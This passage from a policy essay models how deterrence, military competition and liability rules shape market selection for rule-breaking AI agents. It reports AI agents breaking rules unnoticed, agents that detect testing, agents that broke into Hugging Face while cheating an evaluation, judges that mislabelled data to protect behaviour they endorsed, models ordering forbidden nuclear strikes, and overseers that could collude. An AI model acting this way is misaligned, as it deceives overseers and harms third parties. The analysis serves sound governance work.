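Some proposals aim to act before the dependence sets in. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI by the number of tokens, or units of text, it processes, urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax might protect people's incomes, but the government would then lose revenue whenever it switched off an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power that only they could activate or rent out. Citizens could then withhold computing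 power much as workers can withhold labor. That would spread power more widely, but the government would no longer be the only one deciding what to run.

### One training project and millions of agents

Most of the chain of command for stopping a recursion in a few large data centers works. A handful of executives could stop it, just as OpenAI's executives halted the training of new models for two weeks in August. The weak point in the United States is that officials lack a clear legal power to order a company to stop. Congress could create that power before a crisis. If it didn't, the gap would be dangerous, but MAIM could still work because a rival could attack the data centers.

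For agents in use, government control is weakest over copies that developers don't host, and new legal powers would help less there. A government could require developers to keep an off switch for the agents they host, but it would still depend on customers to remove installed copies and could never be sure of finding every downloaded one.

A shutdown that reached only some agents could raise the share that break their rules. Suppose 90% of the agents in a market are hosted and 10% run on people's own hardware, and that 5% of the hosted agents and 55% of the others are weakly constrained. Then 10% of all agents are weakly constrained, as at the start of the earlier example. An order that stopped every hosted agent would remove almost half of the weakly constrained ones, but their share of the agents still running would rise from 10% to 55%. To avoid this, officials would have to know which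 agents broke their rules and be able to reach them wherever they ran.

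## What successful deterrence would change for agents already in use

Suppose every great power expects its rivals to wreck any intelligence recursion it starts, and every government can restrain its own companies. No recursion begins, and nobody has to carry out a threat. This would not directly affect the agents already working in offices, shops and armed forces.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tell "destabilizing" AI projects apart from everyday AI services and to leave the services alone. They model the openness this requires on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They propose deterrence as the response to superweapons and to losing control of a recursion. For the erosion of control, in which competition makes people depend on AI, they recommend other measures, such as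 AI forecasts for decision-makers and legal duties for agents.

The threat therefore does not cover most market selection. No foreign government would attack a data center because a company had replaced a scrupulous bookkeeping agent with an unscrupulous one. Deterrence can affect such choices only indirectly, by changing how many variants exist, how quickly users replace them, how much weak constraints help an agent spread, or how hard its users have to compete.

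### Variety and speed

Deterrence would probably keep more developers in business. In an optimistic story in the 2023 paper, Hendrycks imagines that a careful laboratory, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a price that discourages others from developing their own. Selection would then have few variants to act on. He considers this story highly improbable. A country that won a race to superintelligence might impose a much worse kind of uniformity. MAIM would prevent either outcome if it required a recursion.

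The number of AI suppliers could even grow. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect more countries to seek independent control of the AI they use, which would add national models to the commercial ones. Slower progress at the frontier would also give trailing developers more time to catch up.

Greater variety among agents on the market makes it more likely that one of them has an unusually large advantage. In the worked example, weakly constrained agents start with 10% of the market, spread 5% faster than strongly constrained ones, and reach half the market after 45 replacement cycles. If another 1% of the market starts with a bolder variant that spreads 10% faster than the strongly constrained agents, the two rule-breaking variants together reach half the market after about 36 cycles.

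But a recursion would create its own variety, and much faster. Hendrycks imagines AIs that copy and edit their own code, eventually hundreds or thousands of times per hour. The AIs least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and drift furthest from those programmers' intentions. If each change counted as a replacement cycle, 45 cycles at a thousand per hour would take less than three minutes. No customer, auditor or court could respond in that time. Preventing this is the largest effect successful deterrence could have on selection.

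Compared with the 2026 market, however, deterrence would slow selection much less. Companies could still use AI to assist their research, so they could keep releasing models at about the same pace. They might release somewhat fewer if they stopped automating research well before the threshold to avoid alarming a rival. Suppose users go through 12 replacement cycles a year and new releases prompt half of them. If releases came half as often, users would go through nine cycles a year, and 45 cycles would take five years instead of just under four.

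The other half of the switching would continue, because a company could still move to a competitor's existing product or loosen its current agent's instructions. Even if frontier development stopped completely, companies would have plenty of agents to choose from, and developers might compete harder on price and convenience because they could no longer compete on intelligence.

### A smaller or larger advantage

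How much an agent gains from breaking a rule depends on what the violation earns and how likely someone is to discover it. In most markets, neither has much to do with a recursion. An agent that hides a client's income from the tax office saves the client the same amount whether or not China and the United States have agreed not to pursue superintelligence.

Deterrence might slightly reduce the advantage of weakly constrained agents by keeping agents less capable for longer. An agent with poor judgment will sometimes break a rule when someone is watching, and its user may then replace it. If agents improved more slowly at recognizing when they could break rules unnoticed, weak constraints would remain a liability for longer. But auditors increasingly use AI, and their tools would also improve more slowly. It is hard to predict whether the slowdown would hinder agents or auditors more.

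The remaining part is competition among users, only some of which comes from rivalry between states. Suppose, for illustration, that weakly constrained agents outpace the others by 5 percentage points, and that this rivalry accounts for 2 of them and ordinary commerce for 3. Successful deterrence might eliminate the 2 points. Or it might instead shift the rivalry from the race for superintelligence to the use of existing agents, which could raise the total to 7.

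| Circumstances | Advantage per cycle | Cycles to half the market | Weakly constrained share after 45 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rivalry continues as before | 5% | 45 | 50% |
| State rivalry vanishes | 3% | 74 | 30% |
| State rivalry moves into deployment | 7% | 32 | 70% |
| Penalties outweigh the gains from rule-breaking | −2% | Never | 4% |

Even in the best case for deterrence, weakly constrained agents still reach half the market, but 29 cycles later, or nearly two and a half years if users review their agents monthly. Any advantage eventually has the same result, though at 1% it takes 221 cycles, or more than 18 years. The trend reverses only if weakly constrained agents are at a disadvantage. Peace between governments does not create that disadvantage, because it removes a reason to break rules without adding a penalty for breaking them.

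The split between 2 points and 3 is a guess, and it must differ greatly from one market to another. If state rivalry supplied only half a point of the advantage among bookkeeping agents, removing it would move the halfway mark from 45 cycles to 50. Among agents that pilot military drones, rivalry might supply 4 of the 5 points, and removing it would then move the mark to 221 cycles. Deterrence could therefore help most with military agents, but it would also do the most harm there if it intensified rivalry in deployment.

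Slower releases could offset fiercer rivalry. Weakly constrained agents reach half the market in about 43 months with a 7% advantage and nine cycles a year, and in about 45 months with a 5% advantage and 12 cycles a year. A government that tracked only the share of rule-breaking agents might therefore see almost no change, even though deterrence had slowed releases and intensified competition.

### The competitiveness pillar

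Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry between states to continue. They say the competitiveness part of their strategy "channels great-power rivalry into increasing power and resilience". In their view, deterrence lets a state survive, but a state that wants to shape events must also adopt AI quickly. They give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War, but Germany adopted more systematically and overtook Britain in the Second.

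*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that armed forces secure a supply of drones and use AI in command and control and for cyberattacks. For the economy, it recommends building advanced chips at home and making immigration easier for AI scientists. It suggests that a country's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has, because large numbers of capable agents could rival a skilled workforce. A government that believed this would want its companies to run as many agents as possible. It would have a lot of room to encourage wider use, since fewer than a fifth of American firms used AI in any business function at the start of 2026.

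The competitiveness pillar strengthens selection only if it makes buyers care more about speed and results and less about how agents obtain them. Increasing the number of agents is not enough by itself, because if a country doubles the number it uses but keeps the same mix, the share that is weakly constrained does not change.

Command and control is a likely place for this to happen. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officers who supervise fast AI systems may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". The researchers would put less weight on human approval for each minor engagement than for severe or escalatory attacks. This is sensible if everyone agrees on which attacks are minor. But an officer might compare two agents, one that asks whenever it is in doubt and one that treats most doubtful cases as minor. The second will usually act faster and may win more often in exercises, so the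 officer could choose it without deciding to relax the approval rule.

An agent used for cyberattacks has to get around other people's restrictions, and a buyer who rewards it for doing so may find it hard to tell how firmly the agent keeps to its own restrictions.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a small AI mistake could lead to destructive reprisals before anyone can intervene. They call this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They therefore insist that people oversee key military decisions, and they suggest crisis hotlines and regular exchanges between rivals so that a stray drone does not start a conflict. These safeguards would help, but the rest of the pillar gives armed forces a reason to weaken them. In 2023 Hendrycks predicted that people would check AI systems carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without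 having to correct anything.

### Military adoption in 2026

Armed forces are already moving in the direction the competitiveness pillar recommends. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. Many drones have too little independence to count as AI agents, but a command for autonomous warfare will presumably buy more drones that do count.

Having a single command buy all the drones could affect selection in either direction. When many units each buy their own, a variant that wins exercises can spread from one unit to the next. A single large buyer can test every candidate in the same way and reject the ones that exceed their orders, but if its tests miss a fault, it may install the same faulty agent everywhere.

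Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say AI is entering command systems as well as weapons. Under the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, AI sorts information from every branch of the armed forces so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to include nuclear command, control and communications. Fujimoto and Benz expect an arms race to drive military leaders to replace human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems, until operations become too complex for people to oversee.

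They illustrate the danger of speed with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Procedure required him to notify his superiors, but he judged the report to be a false alarm. Satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. A faster system might have left him no time to doubt the report. The case also complicates the worked example, because Petrov prevented a possible disaster by departing from his rules, so the agent that never breaks a rule is not always the safer one in a weapons system.

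Armed forces don't want every kind of disobedience either. Fujimoto and Benz recount simulations in which language models made military and foreign policy decisions. All five models in one experiment, including GPT-4, tended to escalate. A later experiment with 12 newer models included nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden. These models are now old, but no commander would knowingly buy an agent that behaved like this, so selection should work against it. An agent that is slightly too quick to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile is harder to reject, because it may seem to perform better than others until it shoots down an airliner.

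None of this adoption results from successful deterrence, because no great power has yet given up the pursuit of superintelligence. The evidence from 2026 shows that rivalry in deployment is strong even while that pursuit continues, so there is little reason to expect a stalemate to end that rivalry. The same evidence can't show that rivalry moves into deployment when the pursuit stops.

A stalemate might free money and staff for running more agents. Clancy and Naugle propose to measure a country's power in AI partly by its computing capacity for running agents and partly by how many leading models it can field from the newest and earlier generations. A ban on recursion would mostly restrict progress toward new generations. A government that still wanted to pull ahead could run more agents, and in their diagrams a rival's growing strength is a reason to do so. Their model doesn't include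 estimates of how strong this feedback is, so it identifies a possible arms race but doesn't predict one.

### Rivalry under nuclear stalemate

The Cold War offers a partial test of how a stalemate over the most dangerous weapons affects lesser forms of rivalry. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts more likely, because neither side expects them to end in nuclear war. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. The AI equivalent would be a stalemate over superintelligence that leads governments to compete harder with the agents they are still allowed to use.

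Evidence for the nuclear version is mixed. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that when both countries in a pair have nuclear weapons, the odds of war between them drop steeply but they take more risks in lesser disputes. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different statistical methods and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, or more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

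Nuclear rivals are hard to compare fairly with other pairs of countries, because most pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about and would clash less whatever effect nuclear weapons had. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) therefore compares each of three nuclear rivalries with an artificial one, built by combining other pairs of countries with similar earlier records of conflict. Once both sides had nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan clashed more than their artificial counterpart. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although the data on North Korea cover only a few years.

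The paradox may hold only under certain conditions. Bailo and Goldsmith draw on a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which a country that is weaker but cares more about a dispute can risk limited attacks because its stronger opponent fears that a full response would lead to nuclear war. Pakistan's position on Kashmir fits this description, but even that case is contested. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, accepts that the paradox encouraged violence between the superpowers but argues it does not explain why India refused to retaliate in kind against limited attacks by Pakistan or its proxies.

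More recently, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier results were inconsistent because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict, in which rivals avoid fighting each other openly. They found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. This is the closest parallel to AI, since governments that compete through deployed agents would also be avoiding direct confrontation. However, nuclear states tend to be powerful countries with interests in many places, so some of them would probably have backed opposite sides in foreign wars even without the bomb.

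The nuclear record makes a shift into deployment plausible but does not establish that one would occur. Two differences suggest that the shift could be stronger with AI. First, fear of escalation restrains even small wars between nuclear rivals, whereas a government that fills its ministries and armed forces with agents runs much less risk of provoking sabotage, because MAIM sets the threshold for sabotage at a recursion. Second, the superpower that is behind at the frontier has real strengths in deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many countries depend heavily on Chinese manufacturers for drone and robot parts.

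Sabotage could also lead to a conventional war, which would give governments another reason to arm. According to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the risk of nuclear escalation lowers spending on conventional forces where deterrence depends on making a war damaging for the challenger, since the nuclear risk already does that. It raises spending where deterrence depends on the defender's willingness to escalate, since the defender then needs stronger forces before it will take the risk. MAIM looks more like the second situation, because a rival must be willing to attack a data center and face retaliation. If the result applies to MAIM, governments that rely on it would buy more conventional weapons, including autonomous ones.

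### Dispersed computing

Even a government that trusts deterrence may prepare for its failure by spreading its computers over more sites. Companies also have reason to do this. Clancy and Naugle report that a month after Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in March 2026, it named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the American companies it considered legitimate targets in the Gulf. It then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data center in the United Arab Emirates. Iran did not carry out these threats, but a company that has been named as a target has reason not to keep all its computers at one site.

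A developer that splits one large data center into ten small ones still controls every copy of its agents, and selection among them need not change. The risk comes from dispersal that puts copies under other people's control, on customers' own machines or at military bases. Developers would then find it harder to notice when an agent was breaking rules and to retrain it. In the worked example, they could hold the share of weakly constrained agents at 10% by retraining a little over 4% of them per cycle. If they could reach only half of all agents, they would have to retrain nearly 9% of the weakly constrained agents they could reach.

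Some buyers want local copies for privacy or reliability, so MAIM would not cause all of this dispersal. But a threat against large, visible data centers adds another reason to disperse, and it may do so even if the threat prevents a recursion.

### Less fear of sudden defeat

However, a government would be relieved if no rival could suddenly overtake it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

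Successful deterrence could make armed forces more careful with the agents they already have, because they would no longer fear that the enemy is about to obtain superintelligence. Suppose commanders think that giving their agents more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, and that this would be as bad as losing a war. They should then grant the autonomy only if it lowers the chance of defeat by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose they expect it to lower that chance by 25 points, 20 of which come from their fear about superintelligence. Once deterrence removes that fear, they would expect a reduction of only 5 points and should refuse the autonomy.

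The result depends on where the fear comes from. If 20 of the 25 points came from fear of ordinary enemy drones that react faster than people can, successful deterrence would remove only the other 5. The autonomy would still be worth 20 points, and the commanders would still grant it. The competitiveness pillar assumes that countries can lose in this ordinary way too. Drones and AI-assisted command are also useful in wars that have nothing to do with superintelligence, so this case is probably more common. For most military agents, selection pressure seems more likely to stay the same or grow than to fall.

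Successful deterrence might make governments somewhat more willing to relax commercial competition. Officials often oppose safety rules by arguing that a rival country would take the lead, and that argument is much weaker if no country can use a lead to dominate the others. A legislature could then hold companies responsible for what their agents do without fearing that this would let China win. But deterrence would only remove an obstacle to such rules, and governments would still have to pass them.

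Eventually, Hendrycks and colleagues hope, countries enriched by AI will see more to gain from trade, and relations will improve enough for a slow, jointly supervised recursion. Relations can take a long time to improve. Bailo and Goldsmith note that conflict between China and the Soviet Union increased after both had nuclear weapons and subsided only after about two decades. At one replacement cycle a month, two decades is 240 cycles, enough for weakly constrained agents with even a 1% advantage to take more than half the market.

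## Rules that act directly on deployed agents

Selection works against rule-breaking agents once breaking rules costs their users more than it earns. Courts, insurers and trading partners can raise that cost without an agreement among the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to raise it in their chapter on competitiveness, and the 2023 paper proposes a more speculative one, in which AIs police one another.

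### The penalty that reverses selection

Hendrycks imagines companies that let their agents risk discovery "if the fines do not exceed the profits". For fines to work, they have to exceed the profits on average, counting the many times when nobody notices. Suppose weak constraints bring a user 5% more revenue per replacement cycle, and agents spread in line with what they earn. Let g be this gain, d the chance that the authorities detect the violations in a given cycle, and F the penalty, with g and F measured as shares of one cycle's revenue. Breaking the rules then loses money on average if:

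F > g / d

If the authorities catch one violation in ten, the penalty must exceed half a cycle's revenue. Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 cycles' revenue |
| 5% | 1 cycle's revenue |
| 10% | 50% of a cycle's revenue |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

With monthly cycles, half a cycle's revenue is about two weeks' income, which most companies could survive losing. At 10% detection, a penalty of 70% would turn the 5% advantage into a 2% disadvantage, and weakly constrained agents would slowly lose market share.

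Very low detection is harder to make up for with larger fines, because a small company may not have five cycles' revenue to lose. If it would go bankrupt after paying two cycles' revenue, no fine can deter it unless the detection rate exceeds 2.5%. Wrongful punishments also raise the penalty needed. If the authorities catch 10% of violators but wrongly punish 2% of users who kept the rules, breaking the rules raises the chance of punishment by only 8 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 62.5% of a cycle's revenue.

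Delayed judgments also give weakly constrained agents time to spread. If the first judgments take three years and users ignore the risk until then, these agents' market share will already have grown from 10% to 39%.

Penalties also select for rule-breakers that are harder to detect. Suppose a cautious variant breaks rules only when discovery is unlikely, so that it earns 3% more than a strongly constrained agent and the authorities detect it in only 2% of cycles. A penalty of 70% costs its user 1.4% on average, so the variant still spreads 1.6% faster per cycle than the constrained agent, while the bolder variant dies out. The market would look cleaner at first, but the remaining violations would be harder to find. To stop the cautious variant as well, the authorities would have to detect it in more than 4.3% of cycles.

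### Duties of care, honesty and loyalty

Much of the law depends on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose basing legal rules for AI agents on their acts instead, and giving the agents duties similar to those people already have.

The duty of reasonable care requires an agent to be as cautious as a reasonable person would be in the same circumstances. For example, an agent might give details about weapons materials to a verified professional but not to a stranger. This duty matters most for selection because it covers harm to outsiders, which the market alone is unlikely to penalize.

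The duty not to lie would be stricter for agents than for people, who may legally lie in most situations. An agent could decline to answer but could not say something it knew to be false. Hendrycks and colleagues think this rule would restrict free speech less than a similar rule for people, and would be easier to enforce because people can test an AI. Testing makes lies easier to detect, so even modest penalties might be enough to deter them, although testing works less well on models that recognize when they are being tested.

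The duty does not cover exaggerated sales talk or strategic omissions. If a company could no longer use a sales agent that lied about a vitamin pill, it might prefer one that never mentioned the pill's side effects. Selection would then favor agents that mislead customers without lying, and consumer protection law would have to deal with them.

An agent would also owe its user a duty of loyalty. It would have to put the user's interests first, avoid serving conflicting interests, and tell the user whatever they need to know to give informed consent. Users already want loyal agents, so the duty helps mainly where they cannot recognize disloyalty. But it may be impossible to fulfill completely. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that an agent's loyalty cannot be undivided, because its behavior depends partly on training objectives and company policies that the user never sees. According to Stanford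 HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, Amazon, Google and other large companies have built their own agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. A shopping agent from a company that also sells goods has a conflict of interest.

Loyalty can also favor agents that break rules. An agent that hides a client's income from the tax office serves that client well unless an auditor finds out, so the duty of care has to take priority when it conflicts with loyalty. Within these limits, Hendrycks and colleagues would let customers choose whether they want agents that are fast or thorough, funny or formal. Agents would still compete, but breaking rules would no longer give them an advantage.

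### Identifiers and the Accountable Agents Framework

A person harmed by an agent needs to know whom to sue. Hendrycks and colleagues want each agent to have a unique identifier that links it to a legal entity with humans behind it. They also want agents to refuse to trade with any agent that lacks such a link.

The Center for AI Safety has since developed this idea further. Its Accountable Agents Framework, presented in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), is meant to hold someone accountable for what agents do online, and so build the trust needed for wide adoption. Participants in a workshop that the center hosted in August 2026 designed a system with much the same purpose (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

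In the workshop's design, a company or person registers an agent with an independent registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier for it. Like a license plate, the identifier reveals nothing by itself, but the registry can trace it to the responsible person if the agent causes harm and the proper legal process requires disclosure. The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which can include its model, the tests it has undergone and what its user has authorized it to do. A business dealing with the agent decides how much to check. It might ignore identity for a small purchase but demand proof of authorization before a large transfer.

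Identifiers make rule-breaking less attractive by raising the chance that a violation leads to a penalty. Even without a court, businesses could discourage agents from going unregistered by refusing to trade with them. An unregistered agent with a 5% advantage loses that advantage once such refusals remove slightly under 5% of its potential business. A few large banks and online marketplaces could probably achieve this on their own. But a registered agent can still break rules, so these refusals discourage anonymity more directly than they discourage weak constraints.

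The person linked to an agent also has to be the one responsible for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a national identity system for agents in China, warns of straw principals, people who are legally on record for an agent but not actually responsible for it. A company could register its riskiest agents to a subsidiary with no money. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID requires a human sponsor for every agent and logs what the agent does, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), existing corporate tools like this do not assign enforceable legal liability to anyone.

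Copying also makes agents harder to identify. Hadfield and colleagues note that an agent can split into versions, merge with others or exist for only 20 milliseconds, so an identification system must track its ancestry. Ancestry records would also give researchers some of the data they need to measure selection.

The workshop's other main proposal would supply more of the missing data by having developers publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on how their models behave in use, including how often they cheat. Developers already have most of this information but share little of it. The 2025 AI Agent Index covered 30 leading deployed agents and found that most developers disclose little about safety, according to *Governance & Regulation*. A developer that reported its failures might lose customers to one that did not, so voluntary cards would work best if large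 buyers asked every supplier for them.

Some governments are considering making certain AI-run businesses legal persons, able to sue and be sued. Argentina's Congress has a bill that would do this, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in the summer of 2026. Hadfield and colleagues see possible economic benefits but warn that people could use such a business to escape liability. A company faces almost no penalty if it keeps the profits and leaves the fines to an AI-run business that has no money to pay them.

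### Insurance, collateral and reputation

Hendrycks and colleagues also want services that make agents safer to deal with. Insurance covers the losses agents cause, collateral is money a violator forfeits, and reputation records show how an agent has behaved. They suggest "action firewalls" too, which are intermediaries that check an agent's actions before letting them through. Blocking violations reduces the gain from breaking rules. If a firewall cut that gain from 5% to 2%, the penalty needed at 10% detection would fall from 50% of a cycle's revenue to 20%.

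Insurance can either strengthen a penalty or cancel it. Suppose the penalty is 70% of a cycle's revenue and the chance of detection is 10%. An insurer that knows an agent is weakly constrained would charge at least 7% of each cycle's revenue to insure it. This cost would exceed the 5% gain, and the user would see it when choosing an agent, not years later in court.

But an insurer that can't tell the variants apart has to charge everyone the same. If 10% of the market were weakly constrained, every user would pay a premium of about 0.7%. Weakly constrained agents would then keep their whole 5% advantage, and the insurer would pay their fines. A law that required insurance without giving insurers any way to inspect agents could therefore increase selection for weakly constrained agents. To prevent this, insurers could test agents themselves or leave users to pay most of each fine, which in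 this example means more than five-sevenths.

Collateral solves the problem of companies that cannot pay, and it costs honest users little. A company that deposits half a month's revenue, and could otherwise earn 6% a year on it, gives up about 0.25% of its annual revenue.

Lost business can also be a penalty. An agent that loses a tenth of its customers for five cycles after a violation loses half a cycle's revenue, which matches the threshold at 10% detection. This works only if the violation record follows the agent. If the owner can delete the agent and start an identical copy under a new name, the copy has a clean record, which is another reason for identifiers to track ancestry.

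### The AI Leviathan

Human investigators may be too slow and too few to watch millions of agents. In 2023 Hendrycks suggested an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that restrains any AI that defects. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people need a common sovereign to keep them from preying on one another.

AIs that raised the detection rate from 10% to 50% would cut the penalty needed for deterrence from 50% of a cycle's revenue to 10%. They could also respond quickly enough to stop some violations in progress. The more they restrained defectors, the less an agent would gain from defecting, and the safer it would be for other users to run agents that follow their rules.

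The overseers could collude with the agents they are supposed to restrain, or with one another against humans. Evidence from 2026 supports this concern. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated through a package manager and were trying to cheat on an evaluation. It also describes Claude-based judges that knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behavior they endorsed.

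That experiment concerned training, and 86% was the worst result. But if overseers noticed half of all violations and concealed 86% of those, they would report only 7% of violations, less than the 10% that human authorities are assumed to detect. The necessary penalty would then rise to 71% of a cycle's revenue. Using overseers from several developers would make collusion harder, though models with similar training may share the same biases. People would also need to recheck a random sample of cases. An AI Leviathan is thus useful as an addition to human enforcement, but making it the only enforcer would be reckless.

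### What existing laws reach

Three American state laws apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to have safety frameworks, manage risks and report critical incidents, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

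These laws could reduce rule-breaking by pushing developers to find problems and correct them in the next version. They do much less to change which agents customers choose, because they apply to frontier developers and not to, say, an accounting firm that picks an unscrupulous agent. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about 2.4% of the $42 million that a developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns in a monthly cycle. That is too little to offset a 5% gain, even if the state caught every violation. Audits and published incidents may matter more, because they give customers and insurers information they can act on.

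A less prominent California law, AB 316, applies more broadly, covering anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. It stops them from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defense. The accounting firm could not escape liability simply by saying that its agent acted on its own. *Acting with AI* notes that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between user and developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

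Such gaps weaken the penalty. If victims win only half the cases where they detect a violation, because each defendant blames another, an effective detection rate of 10% falls to 5% and the necessary penalty doubles to a full cycle's revenue. The policy organization interface cites a clearer rule in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. For agents, liability should depend on who can prevent the violation. A user who told an agent not to get caught should pay for the result, but a developer is better placed to fix an agent that ignores clear instructions to obey the law.

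The break-in at Hugging Face is an early test, and a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating it. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents instead of management's decisions may end up helping the company defend itself. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies also face new lawsuits over loss of control. If the plaintiffs win large damages, existing law may be a stronger constraint than the new state laws.

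The European Union's AI Act binds developers and the businesses that use their systems. It applies to companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. But amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. ComplexDiscovery reports that these duties will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 if the AI is built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the amendments did not defer the transparency duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people.

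| Law | Whom it binds | Main effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| California AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users | No standalone defense of autonomy | In force |
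| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and users | Controls on high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

European fines can be much larger than New York's. For most violations, the AI Act allows up to 3% of a large company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Three percent of a year's revenue is 36% of a month's, so if the fine punished a single month of violations, regulators would need to catch about 14% of violations to reverse the 5% advantage. A single fine for a whole year of violations would be less than the company gained from them, even if detection were certain. Regulators therefore need to fine companies repeatedly or also make them give up their gains.

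### Strict and lax jurisdictions

The main objection to all these rules is that a strict jurisdiction may lose business to a lax one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules for agents could harm a country's economy and thereby its security. Hadfield and colleagues describe a similar problem in finance, where tight limits on access to bank payments might drive agents to cryptocurrencies.

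How much a rule disadvantages a country's own developers depends on whether it applies where companies build agents or where people use them. If a country restricts only its own developers, foreign ones can sell weakly constrained agents to its citizens and take over the market. A rule covering every agent used in the country holds domestic and foreign developers to the same constraints there. Businesses that use agents in the country and export would still be at a disadvantage abroad, but a hospital or local accounting firm can't easily avoid the rule by relocating, because its customers are local.

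Companies sometimes follow a large market's rules worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules are the EU's. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple adopted USB-C for iPhones worldwide, since making two kinds of phone would have been costly. But when the EU made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple at first allowed them only in Europe, because software is easy to vary by country. After Europe's 2018 privacy law, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users who lived outside Europe from contracts with its Irish company to contracts under American law.

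AI agents could follow either pattern. The Brussels effect is likely to be stronger for traits that developers train into a model than for side-constraints that users add. Training a separate model for each market is expensive, so if Europe demands honesty, developers may sell the same honest model everywhere. Instructions cost almost nothing to change, so a company could tell its agent never to break the law in Paris but just not to get caught elsewhere.

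A strict country's share of a company's revenue also matters. Suppose a company runs identical agents everywhere and earns 30% of its revenue in that country. If the country catches 10% of violations and fines the company 70% of a cycle's local revenue, the expected fine is 2.1% of the company's total revenue, less than the 5% gain. The fine would have to exceed 167% of local revenue to change the company's choice. Basing the fine on worldwide revenue, as the AI Act does, makes up for the country's small share.

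So far, American states have not competed to have the weakest rules. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added audits. These laws cost developers little, however, compared with rules that would make them change their products. The European delay is better evidence for the objection, since the amendments were part of a wider effort to reduce burdens on business. But the EU only postponed its duties for high-risk systems. A country worried about competitiveness could also start with rules that make agents easier to trust, such as requiring identifiers, because these may attract customers.

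Domestic rules are usually enough when an agent's user, its victims and the user's competitors are all in the same country. When an agent in one country harms people in another, the rules need cooperation between countries, because the victims' courts may have no way to identify the user or collect damages. Registries would have to answer requests from foreign courts, and governments would have to enforce one another's judgments. These measures would still miss some agents run privately from published weights.

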